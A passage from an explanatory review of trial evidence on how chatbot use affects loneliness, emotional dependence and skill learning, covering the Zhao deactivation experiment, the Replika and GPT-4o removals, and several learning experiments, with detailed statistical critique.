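None of these trials assigned anyone to use a chatbot for three hours a day. To estimate that effect from a trial of ten minutes a day, we need to know how harm grows with daily use. Suppose ten minutes a day raises loneliness by 0.04 SD. If each extra minute does the same harm, three hours would raise it by 0.72 SD, a large effect. If the harm comes from one conversation replacing a call to a friend, the extra hours might add almost nothing. We can't tell which is true from a trial that tests only one amount of daily use.

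A more basic problem is that the people who choose heavy use may react differently from everybody else. Suppose that one person in ten would use a chatbot heavily if left alone. Daily conversations make these people 0.3 SD lonelier, but slightly cheer up the other nine, who become 0.05 SD less lonely. In a trial that assigns everyone at random, the average effect is

0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.015 SD.

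The trial would suggest a tiny benefit even though chatbots harm everyone who uses them heavily in real life. With the signs reversed, it would suggest a tiny harm even though the people who choose heavy use benefit a great deal. Even a trial as large as the French one would be unlikely to detect an average effect this small, which would mostly reflect people who would never become heavy users.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) provides some evidence that choice matters. In two of its studies, participants had a single conversation with an assigned partner, either a person or an AI, and then rated the emotional support and advice they received. These ratings don't measure loneliness, and the conversations averaged only about a dozen exchanges. Still, the result suggests that trials of assigned use could underestimate how much people like the conversations they seek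 out. According to the paper's full title, AI support also shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it, so a few assigned conversations might lead some people to choose more later.

People who choose a chatbot for company also start in different circumstances from people who are assigned one. CRÉDOC found that emotional use of AI was associated with distress and loneliness. A contented man whom researchers ask to chat about his day has friends to return to when the trial ends, but a man who downloads a companion app after a breakup may not. Researchers who assign people at random deliberately ignore these circumstances, but a chatbot's effect may depend on them.

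Payment makes it hard to study dependence in these trials. Guingrich and Graziano sent reminders and offered a bonus of $10 a week to people who did their task every day. Someone who opened Replika for 21 days in a row might have needed its company or wanted the money. Researchers could learn more from what people did once nobody was paying them. In Li's trial, students assigned to Sam were less likely to keep chatting afterwards than students with a human partner were to keep texting. This suggests that two weeks with a supportive chatbot doesn't make most students dependent on it. But if one student in fifty became strongly attached, the group assigned to Sam would probably contain only about two such students, who would barely affect the comparison.

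Guingrich and Graziano cite earlier research suggesting that people need about a week of regular contact to develop a relationship with a chatbot, so a two-week trial may include only one week of that relationship. Extending the trial to a year would help, but more people would ignore their assignments over time, as bored chatbot users stopped and curious members of the comparison group started. To study people who already rely on a chatbot, researchers can instead take it away from a randomly chosen half of them, much as Zhao and colleagues did with regular ChatGPT users.

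## Taking the chatbot away from regular users

Ruth has already used a chatbot every day for a year, so researchers can't assign her to start, but they can assign her to stop. They call this a deactivation experiment. If chatbots have been making people lonelier, users randomly chosen to give them up should become less lonely than users who keep them.

The method comes from research on social media, where the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues used it to study Facebook and Instagram. Zhao and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people who give up social media can socialise more offline and feel better. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Dora Zhao says her team chose the method for chatbots because many adoption trials already existed, AI assistants had become common, and the team wanted to know what sustained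 use does to people. Adoption trials will also become harder to run as people who have never used a chatbot become rarer.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on the recruitment website Prolific. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The team invited 1,250 people and enrolled 625. They grouped participants by how heavily they used ChatGPT and how old their accounts were, then randomised within those groups so that both sides of the trial had a similar mix of users. 306 people had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day.

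A browser extension enforced the break by blocking 36 AI sites. Blocking a site in Chrome doesn't affect the app on someone's phone, so the extension also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It didn't check accounts with other assistants, so the team would have known that someone used Gemini on a phone only if that person admitted it. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules. Participants earned $80 for keeping to them for two weeks or $5.71 for one day, plus up to $22.25 for answering surveys.

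The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group. The first four rows come from the main surveys and the last three from short daily questionnaires.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | No |
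| Social interactions per day | 0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising per day | 0.13 | No |
| Time spent working per day | −0.05 | No |

If the SD on the 20-question loneliness scale is 10 points, a fall of 0.10 SD is equivalent to each person moving one answer by one step. People who gave up AI felt slightly less lonely, but their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

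The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that the two-week group spent more time socialising. The evidence only partly supports this. The average difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the gap widened by 0.024 SD a day, or about 0.3 SD over the fortnight, and that trend was statistically significant.

Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered a final survey. Those who had given up AI for two weeks were 0.16 SD less lonely than the others, after adjusting for loneliness at the start (p = 0.02). The effect could easily have stayed constant rather than grown from 0.10 to 0.16, since the p-values imply 95% ranges of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the first estimate and 0.03 to 0.30 for the second.

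### Daily use and account age

Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of stopping was about the same however long people said they had spent with AI each day (interaction 0.002 SD, p = 0.97). If heavy use does more harm, we would expect the heaviest users to benefit most.

That estimate is tiny but imprecise. Its 95% range runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so people whose daily use was one standard deviation above average could have benefited nearly twice as much as the average participant, or hardly at all. The trial also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, and participants estimated their own time, which makes it harder to tell moderate users from heavy ones.

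The break reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts (−0.109 SD, p = 0.02). If the team measured account age in SDs, as they did their outcomes, the break made someone whose account was one SD older than average about 0.21 SD less lonely, but didn't help someone whose account was one SD newer than average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a chatbot becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years, which is relevant to whether harm builds up. But they randomised the break, not account age, so other differences between long-standing and newer users could explain the result.

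### Whether people asked each other for help instead

More than four-fifths of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial tests the idea that using a chatbot for practical tasks can make people lonely by replacing conversations. For example, when Ruth asks a chatbot to explain a letter from her pension fund instead of ringing her father, they miss the chat they would have had about his health.

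The team tested part of this explanation with a mediation analysis. They estimated how much the break changed people's social lives after one week, and how strongly social life after one week predicted loneliness at the end. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that may have passed through social life. Time spent socialising may account for −0.025 SD (95% range −0.057 to −0.001), roughly a quarter of the total effect, and satisfaction with social contact for −0.054 SD, roughly half. These figures overlap and can't be added together, because people who spend more time with friends also tend to be more satisfied with their social lives.

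Only the first step of this analysis rests on random assignment. Nobody randomised how much people socialised in the first week, so something else, such as a bad month, could explain its link to later loneliness. Satisfaction with one's social life is also so close to loneliness that we may learn little about causes from the link between them. And the analysis doesn't show why people socialised more. They could have asked friends for help or been bored.

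The participants' own accounts give more direct evidence. After the break, the two-week group described in writing how their social interactions had changed, and software sorted the answers by topic. About 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or worse experience. In their answers, 18.8% described seeking more contact with others. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. Slightly more mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions (9.2%), or being more present in conversations (8.5%).

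About 20 people make up that 7.7%. If the whole effect on loneliness had come from them, each would have become

0.10 / 0.077 ≈ 1.3 SD

less lonely, or 13 points on the 20-to-80 scale. A few requests for recipes are unlikely to do that. The true number of people who asked others for help was probably higher, because the question was about social life in general and many may not have thought to mention it. Even so, other changes probably contributed, such as spending less time on a screen. Without the one-day group's answers for comparison, we also can't tell how many people would have reported an improvement anyway.

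An experiment supports the idea that AI displaces human help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) had 248 office workers read short descriptions of work tasks, some done with AI and some without, and rate how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help afterwards. AI lowered the ratings by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and was also statistically significant for checking a piece of work (0.26). The drop for looking up information (0.12) could be due to chance. Some participants said they wouldn't bother a colleague with a factual question anyway.

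If this pattern holds in real offices, Ruth loses little company by asking a chatbot for a date or a definition, and more by asking it for ideas. But people rated what they would do in an imagined situation, and everyone saw tasks both with and without AI, so many could have guessed the study's purpose. Wanting less help after receiving some is also unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the lost conversations would have made anyone less lonely. Chow and colleagues did find that people expected to ask for more help, by 0.31 points, when coworkers could see their exchanges with the AI in a shared workspace than when they used it privately.

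The two-week group worked about as long as before and saw more people. If AI mainly freed up time for friends, they should have worked longer and socialised less. The trial didn't establish how much work people completed or how good it was, so they may have got less done in those hours.

### Weaknesses of the trial and the authors' replies

By the end of the break, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The one-day group had the easier task, but more of them may have left because they had only $5.71 at stake instead of $80. If contented, busy people were the most likely to drop out of the one-day group, those who remained would be unusually lonely, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it was.

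The bounding method from the French trial shows roughly how far dropout could have skewed the result. Removing about 14% of the two-week group's respondents from one end of the bell curve moves the average by 0.25 SD, or by about 0.15 SD if adjusting for starting loneliness removes 40% of the spread. With the smaller shift, the true result could lie anywhere between a benefit of 0.25 SD and a harm of 0.05 SD. These are worst cases, and nothing suggests that the dropouts were so extreme. Zhao and colleagues also gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts, and the estimates were similar. This check assumes that people who left were like those who stayed with the same recorded characteristics, so it can't detect a difference that nobody recorded.

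Another concern is that participants knew whether they were abstaining and reported their own loneliness and social contact. Someone who has gone two weeks without ChatGPT may expect to feel more connected and answer accordingly. The comparison group's one-day break was meant to make the study's purpose harder to guess, but people told to quit for two weeks can still guess fairly well what the researchers are looking for.

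The team could partly check one of the final survey's answers against usage records. The two-week group reported spending much less time with AI after the break than the one-day group did (0.43 SD less), but the records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The two-week group may have exaggerated how far they had cut back, in which case they could have exaggerated their social improvement too. However, the records cover only ChatGPT, and the estimate of time from them is too imprecise to rule out a large reduction. Participants who wanted to please the researchers would also presumably have reported better moods and higher well-being, and they didn't.

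Dolan points out that the team designed the trial to detect an effect of at least 0.30 SD and found one of about 0.10 SD. A trial can detect smaller effects than planned if it measures people repeatedly, as this one did, so the result isn't necessarily due to chance. But only an estimate of about 0.09 SD or more would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the trial would have had about a one-in-five chance of a significant result, and any such result would have overstated the effect by at least three-quarters. The true benefit may therefore be smaller than 0.10 SD.

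The result is also close to the usual threshold for significance. The team registered loneliness and emotional state in advance as two separate predictions but didn't correct for testing both. The simplest correction would double the p-value from 0.028 to 0.056. The result two weeks later was narrowly significant after a correction, with a p-value of 0.047.

Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare people's loneliness at the end of the break with their loneliness at the start. They instead used all the surveys taken along the way and added demographic characteristics to the analysis. They report that a start-to-end comparison gave estimates of similar size in the same direction, and that leaving out the demographic characteristics made little difference. This is reassuring about the size of the effect, but an estimate from fewer surveys would be less certain, so the planned analysis might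 not have given a statistically significant result.

Finally, the recruits had all agreed to quit for $40 a week. Someone who relies on ChatGPT to do her job, or talks to it every night, might refuse ten times that amount. The results apply to regular users who are willing to give it up, and we can't tell whether more attached users would gain more from a break or suffer during it. OpenAI funded the participants' payments through a mental health grant. The researchers say they had already decided to study ChatGPT and the company had no role in the work, and the findings don't reflect well on it.

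### Harm from use or benefit from a break

Even a perfect version of this trial would measure the effect of stopping, which can differ from the effect of having started. Suppose Ruth had ten friendly conversations a week before she started using a chatbot. Here are two possible histories.

| | Before the chatbot | With the chatbot | During the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot displaced conversations | 10 | 8 | 10 |
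| Chatbot displaced nothing | 10 | 10 | 12 |

In both histories, Ruth has two extra conversations a week during the break, so a deactivation experiment would give the same result. In the second, the chatbot had never reduced the time she spent with people. She talks to more people during the break because she had built her working habits around the chatbot and suddenly has to ask others how to do things. Or she may enjoy the challenge, tell her friends about it, and put her phone away at dinner. After a few months, she would find other tools and the novelty would fade.

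Some of the findings fit this second history. At the final survey, the two-week group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, which could come from having completed a difficult task. They also stayed less lonely after they went back to using AI. If current use were causing the loneliness, we would expect some of it to return, unless they had cut back or the friendships they had revived continued. But the gap in social contact widened during the two weeks, whereas a novelty effect would probably have shrunk.

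Researchers could improve the comparison group by paying its members the same $80 to give up something else for two weeks, such as streaming video. This would test whether quitting AI has any benefit beyond that of quitting a habit. Researchers could also extend the break to six months, by which time people would have settled into new routines.

### When a company takes the chatbot away

People who volunteer for a deactivation experiment, in which they take a break from a chatbot, are unlikely to be those who would find the break most distressing. Companies sometimes remove or alter a chatbot without asking users, which also affects the people such an experiment misses. Their reactions are evidence about emotional dependence, which is partly defined by distress at separation.

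In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". About seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version.

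*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. There was no comparable shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so neither the season nor routine complaints about updates explain the change. Posts containing phrases linked to mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

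That is a fivefold increase in the share of posts, but at most 63 people wrote them, out of 3,784 who posted and about 2.5 million who used the app. The mix of people posting also changed, as the number of posts per day quadrupled and upset users had more reason to write than contented ones. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, they found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 the writer linked it to losing their Replika altogether. Some people were distressed, but the forum posts can't show how common this was.

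The team also asked 120 people, recruited through Replika's official online communities with the help of its chief executive, to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated how much they would mourn their Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (75 for each), so they seem to have distinguished grief from disappointment. In another survey, of 101 users from Reddit, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend. They felt no closer to colleagues than to apps and brands, which led De Freitas's team to suggest that they may be more reclusive than most people.

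A less selected group reacted in the same direction. The researchers recruited 320 users of various companion apps through Prolific and asked them to imagine an update. Those whose imagined companion turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, against 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The rating for a cold companion was lower, at 39, when users had the option to restore the old version. Random assignment makes this a sound comparison of the two imagined updates, but people may be poor judges of how they would feel after a real one.

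Users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that outside developers would lose access to GPT-4o that February, and users again protested that its successors were cold.

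Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work, including 6% that did both. One person who ran a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow". Being upset at losing a chatbot therefore isn't always a sign of emotional dependence. Only 381 accounts wrote all the posts, an average of nearly four each, and people who barely noticed the removal had little reason to use a protest hashtag. The share of all ChatGPT users who felt the same way could therefore be far smaller than these percentages.

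Other studies found the same grief in similar places. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners mourning companions they no longer recognised after the switch to GPT-5. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that people on five Reddit forums about AI companions differed in whether they thought the loss was final and whom they blamed for it.

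A chatbot's purpose seems to affect how people react. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) summarises a later comparison of Reddit posts about the two events. Both provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express distress and to long for the old version. De Freitas interprets this as separation distress, like that felt by people parted from someone they rely on for comfort.

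This is good evidence that some users meet the definition of emotional dependence, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot had harmed them before it changed. People mourn a dog because it was good company, and some Replika users may likewise have been better off with their companion than without it. If GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, some of the anger was also an ordinary complaint about a worse product.

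The recruits in the deactivation experiment agreed to quit for $40 a week, and the protesters cared enough to campaign. Most users belong to neither group. A company already planning to retire a model could study these users by retiring it a month early for a random half of the model's users. It could then survey both halves about their mood, sleep and contact with other people, including the many who would never post about the retirement.

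## Testing learners without AI after they practised with it

Researchers who took ChatGPT away from regular users for two weeks asked them how long they worked without it but didn't test how well they worked. To study skill, researchers usually assign people at random to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without AI. If the people who practised with AI score lower, they learned less from the practice.

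Suppose Ruth's charity asks her to prepare budgets, which she has never done. She practises on ten problems with a chatbot that can solve nine of them, and copies its answers. She gets nine right whether or not she understands them. Her practice score measures what she and the chatbot can do together. To find out what Ruth has learned, somebody has to test her without the chatbot.

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people hand mental work to something outside their heads, such as a shopping list. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, explain how it could reduce learning. People learn a method by working through its steps, and a finished solution removes that work. Reading a solution can also feel like understanding it, so learners may stop before they can solve a problem themselves. Long before ChatGPT, researchers noticed that learners who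 kept requesting hints from tutoring software until it revealed the answer tended to learn less.

Giving work to a tool does no harm when the learner isn't trying to learn that work. If Ruth is learning to budget and uses a calculator for the sums, she still has to decide what to include. A chatbot could therefore help or hinder her, depending on which part of the work she gives it.

### School mathematics with an open chatbot or a guarded tutor

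*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial consisted of four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics course. Students had a lesson from their teacher, practised, and then took an exam without AI.

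Some students practised without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest used GPT Tutor, which had instructions to help students find the answer without giving it away. Compared with students who had no AI, GPT Base users scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam, while GPT Tutor users scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

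These percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. To turn them into marks, suppose those students averaged 30 out of 100 both in practice and on the exam. (Their real practice average must have been below about 44, because 127% more than 44 is 100.)

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 30 | 30 × 1.48 = 44.4 | 30 × 2.27 = 68.1 |
| Exam without AI | 30 | 30 × 0.83 = 24.9 | About 30 |

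GPT Base raised practice marks by 14.4 but lowered exam marks by 5.1, so a teacher who saw only the practice marks would have wrongly concluded that it helped students learn. Students who used GPT Tutor scored 23.7 marks higher in practice than those who used GPT Base, and about 5 marks higher on the exam. GPT Tutor therefore prevented the harm, but although it more than doubled practice marks, its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised alone.

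The lower exam score may mean that GPT Base users learned less than they could have, rather than that they lost a skill. For example, if all the students would have scored 10 before their teacher's lesson, those without AI gained 20 marks and GPT Base users gained 14.9, about a quarter less.

The result also depends on the comparison group, whose students worked through the same problems by themselves. A student who would otherwise have skipped the practice might still learn something by doing it with GPT Base. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) therefore recommends two comparison groups, one that practises without AI and one that does no extra practice.

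Maier and colleagues point out that most practice conversations with GPT Base included at least one request for a solution, which fits the offloading explanation. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so they would have had little reason to change their habits. The trial benefits from real lessons and a real curriculum, but it took place in only one school. Students in the same classroom also share a teacher, which makes the estimates less precise than one would expect from the number of students.

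### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning a professional skill may be more careful than teenagers doing exercises. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and were told to finish as fast as possible. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and explaining the concepts.

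The AI group scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 SD (p = 0.010). This 17% probably doesn't mean the same as the 17% in the Turkish trial. The newsletter Engineer's Codex gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks. If the AI group had scored 17% lower in relative terms, the comparison group would have averaged

4.15 / 0.17 ≈ 24.4 points,

and the AI group about 20.3, or 75%. But Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six styles of working, and only one of the styles had an average above 68%. The 17% is therefore more likely to be a difference in percentage points, which would make the relative fall larger than 17%.

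With only 26 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The groups also happened to differ slightly at the start. Six people in the comparison group got full marks on a check of what they already knew about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group, but the AI group finished the warm-up exercise faster.

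The AI users took about 19.5 minutes and the comparison group about 23, a difference that could be due to chance. Some AI users spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the comparison group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Average scores were between 24% and 39% for the three styles in which people left most of the thinking to the AI. They were between 65% and 86% for the other three, in which people asked for explanations, asked only about concepts, or had the AI write code and then made sure they understood it. But people weren't assigned to these styles, so *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) treats the comparison between them as only descriptive, while the average effect of AI access in this trial is causal. A programmer who grasps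 the concepts quickly may ask better questions and would also do better on the quiz without an assistant. Each style also had only about four people.

### Giving up after a few minutes of help

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) examined whether people also become less willing to try. They recruited 1,222 Americans for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants answered questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without AI. The assistant already had the solution to each fraction problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final questions. People could skip any question, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

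| | Solved, AI group | Solved, no AI | Difference (SD) | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass that check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, it removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group.

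Suppose both groups began with the same share of people who couldn't do fractions. About 24% of the remaining AI group would then be people whom the check should have removed. If they solved a fifth of the final problems, the average for everyone else in the AI group would be

(0.57 − 0.24 × 0.20) / 0.76 ≈ 0.69.

The gap between the groups would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 5. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment, adding a short test before anyone had access to AI. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups and found a gap of 6 points (0.20 SD), which is the better estimate for fractions. With three final problems each, a gap of that size means one fewer correct answer for every five or six people.

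Part of the gap comes from people who didn't try. In the second experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 6 percentage points lower and its skip rate was 3 points higher. If the group would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, skipping accounts for half of the gap. The same calculation gives about half for the other two experiments. Someone who skips a fraction problem in a survey with flat pay may still know how to solve it. She may skip it because working unaided suddenly feels slow or because she is annoyed that the assistant has gone, and she might try harder if the answer affected her job.

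Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. People who get answers in seconds may come to expect every task to be that quick, which makes their own work feel harder by comparison. They also miss the experience of struggling with a problem and solving it, so they don't find out what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers (61%) solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints or clarifications (27%) solved 76%. The lower scores of people who asked for answers may partly reflect self-selection, so this comparison doesn't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe. People who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without access to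 AI. Neither of those groups had help from AI, so the 12-point gap must come from something else, most likely the kind of person who ignores an available assistant. All these groups did about equally well on the earlier test, but it had three easy problems and would have missed many differences in skill and patience.

### Logic puzzles with a price on help

One way around this self-selection is to influence how often people ask for help without deciding for them. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did this in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* by charging for help. They analysed data from 124 American graduates who solved puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. The helper was a simulated AI rather than a chatbot, and each request revealed the correct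 position of one randomly chosen object.

Wu and colleagues randomly assigned people to have no helper, a cheap one or an expensive one. Each request cost 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents of bonus pay) with the cheap helper and 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents) with the expensive one. Participants chose how often to ask, so only the comparison between the three groups is randomized.

The experiment gives weak evidence of harm. People with the cheap helper asked for help 6.7 times on average, and those with the expensive one asked 3.3 times. With practice, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without a helper, 1.66 with the expensive one and 1.32 with the cheap one. This is the order we would expect if help reduced learning. However, the researchers report the difference between the cheap helper and no helper as significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test,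 which can detect harm but not benefit. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2.

Accuracy on the last puzzles was about the same in all three groups. People who had used the cheap helper took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those without a helper, a clearly significant difference. But people with the expensive helper took 87 seconds, so access to help didn't slow everyone down.

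The other findings compare people by how they chose to use help. People who had asked for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who never asked, but those who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for initial ability, the number of requests no longer predicted how much people improved, but the share of time they spent working on their own before asking for help did. An extra minute of independent work, out of 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final part.

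This fits the offloading explanation, since someone who thinks for two minutes before asking gets more practice than someone who asks immediately. But the researchers describe the link as an association, because the people who worked longer on their own may have been more determined or enjoyed the puzzles more. They could test the explanation by blocking the helper for the first two minutes of each puzzle for a random half of participants.

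### Trials where AI did no harm or helped

In other trials, learners who had practised with AI did as well as those who had practised without it, or better. In August 2026, Maier and colleagues had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test without AI. Their chatbot gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for it. People who had practised with it got 62% of the test right, against 65% for those who had practised without AI, a difference that chance could easily explain.

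This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding for fractions. The gap of three percentage points is about 0.09 SD here, and its 95% range runs from 0.32 SD worse to 0.14 SD better, which includes the 0.20 SD fall they found. If the harm really was smaller, the extra step may explain it. Fewer than 40% of people with this chatbot ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in the earlier experiment said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers.

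Maier and colleagues also tested whether feedback would lead people to offload less. After each practice problem, some participants received a short message describing how they had used the chatbot and what that meant for their practice, without telling them to use it less. The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test (odds ratio 1.51). About as many people asked for at least one answer with the messages as without them, but they were less likely to do so again on the next problem (56% of the time, against 70%).

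People who received only these messages got 67% of the test right, close to the 65% of those without AI. This suggests that people can use a chatbot and still learn about as much as they would alone. But the evidence for the improvement is weak. The p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided 95% range for the odds ratio (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which would mean no effect. Giving some participants fewer practice points when they asked for complete answers had no significant effect on how often they asked or on their test scores.

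Trials of AI tutors have produced learning gains. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to study with a textbook alone, an AI tutor that required them to read first, or an unrestricted AI tutor. Tutoring improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. Students earned a reward for doing well on the exam, so they had a reason to learn the material as well as finish the exercises.

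*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a trial with 274 people. Those who received mathematics hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. This comparison favours AI, because a learner who is stuck and has no help may learn nothing from a problem. In both fraction studies, by contrast, even participants without AI saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. A chatbot can add more for people who have no other help.

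*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested students again after a delay, which helps show whether their learning lasted. Students did best when the AI tutor was combined with a system designed to keep them practising until they had mastered a skill. The gains were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practised. Students with AI were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake, so the tutor seems to have helped when they had already tried and failed.

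AI can also leave people's skill unchanged. Trattner describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of decisions in a changing situation. They did better with AI assistance, but afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. The participants may have made enough of the decisions themselves to learn as much as they would have without it.

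The trials differ in subject, participants and comparison group, so no single feature of the AI can explain all the results. But the harm is clearest where learners could get a finished answer with almost no effort. The Turkish trial provides the best evidence that this matters, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to the open chatbot or the guarded tutor. Together, the trials show that practising with an ordinary chatbot, which gives answers on request, can reduce learning, but they don't show that practising with AI generally does.

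### A month of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed participants for four weeks. In 40-minute sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. They judged four items alone, discussed those four with a chatbot that tried to correct their mistakes, and then judged new items alone.

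Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. On the new items immediately afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. With four new items per session, each person got about 0.6 more wrong on average. The whole decline came from people mistaking fabricated items for real ones.

The trial had no group that judged news for a month without AI, which Trattner calls the main limit on what it can show about causes. People may have done worse in the third session because they were bored or because its fabrications were more convincing. The judgments people made at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, are a better measure of lasting skill. They were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4, but the 95% range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that people recovered between sessions, and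 that fatigue or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least part of the sharper decline.

Of the 105 people who enrolled, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, leaving 67. Because the analysis includes only people who completed all three sessions, a change in who took part can't explain the decline. But the result might not apply to the people who dropped out.

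An earlier experiment by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), tested 80 people in a single session. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot, then returned to 60% on new items. They had learned nothing they could apply to new items, but were no worse than before.

### How long people practised with AI

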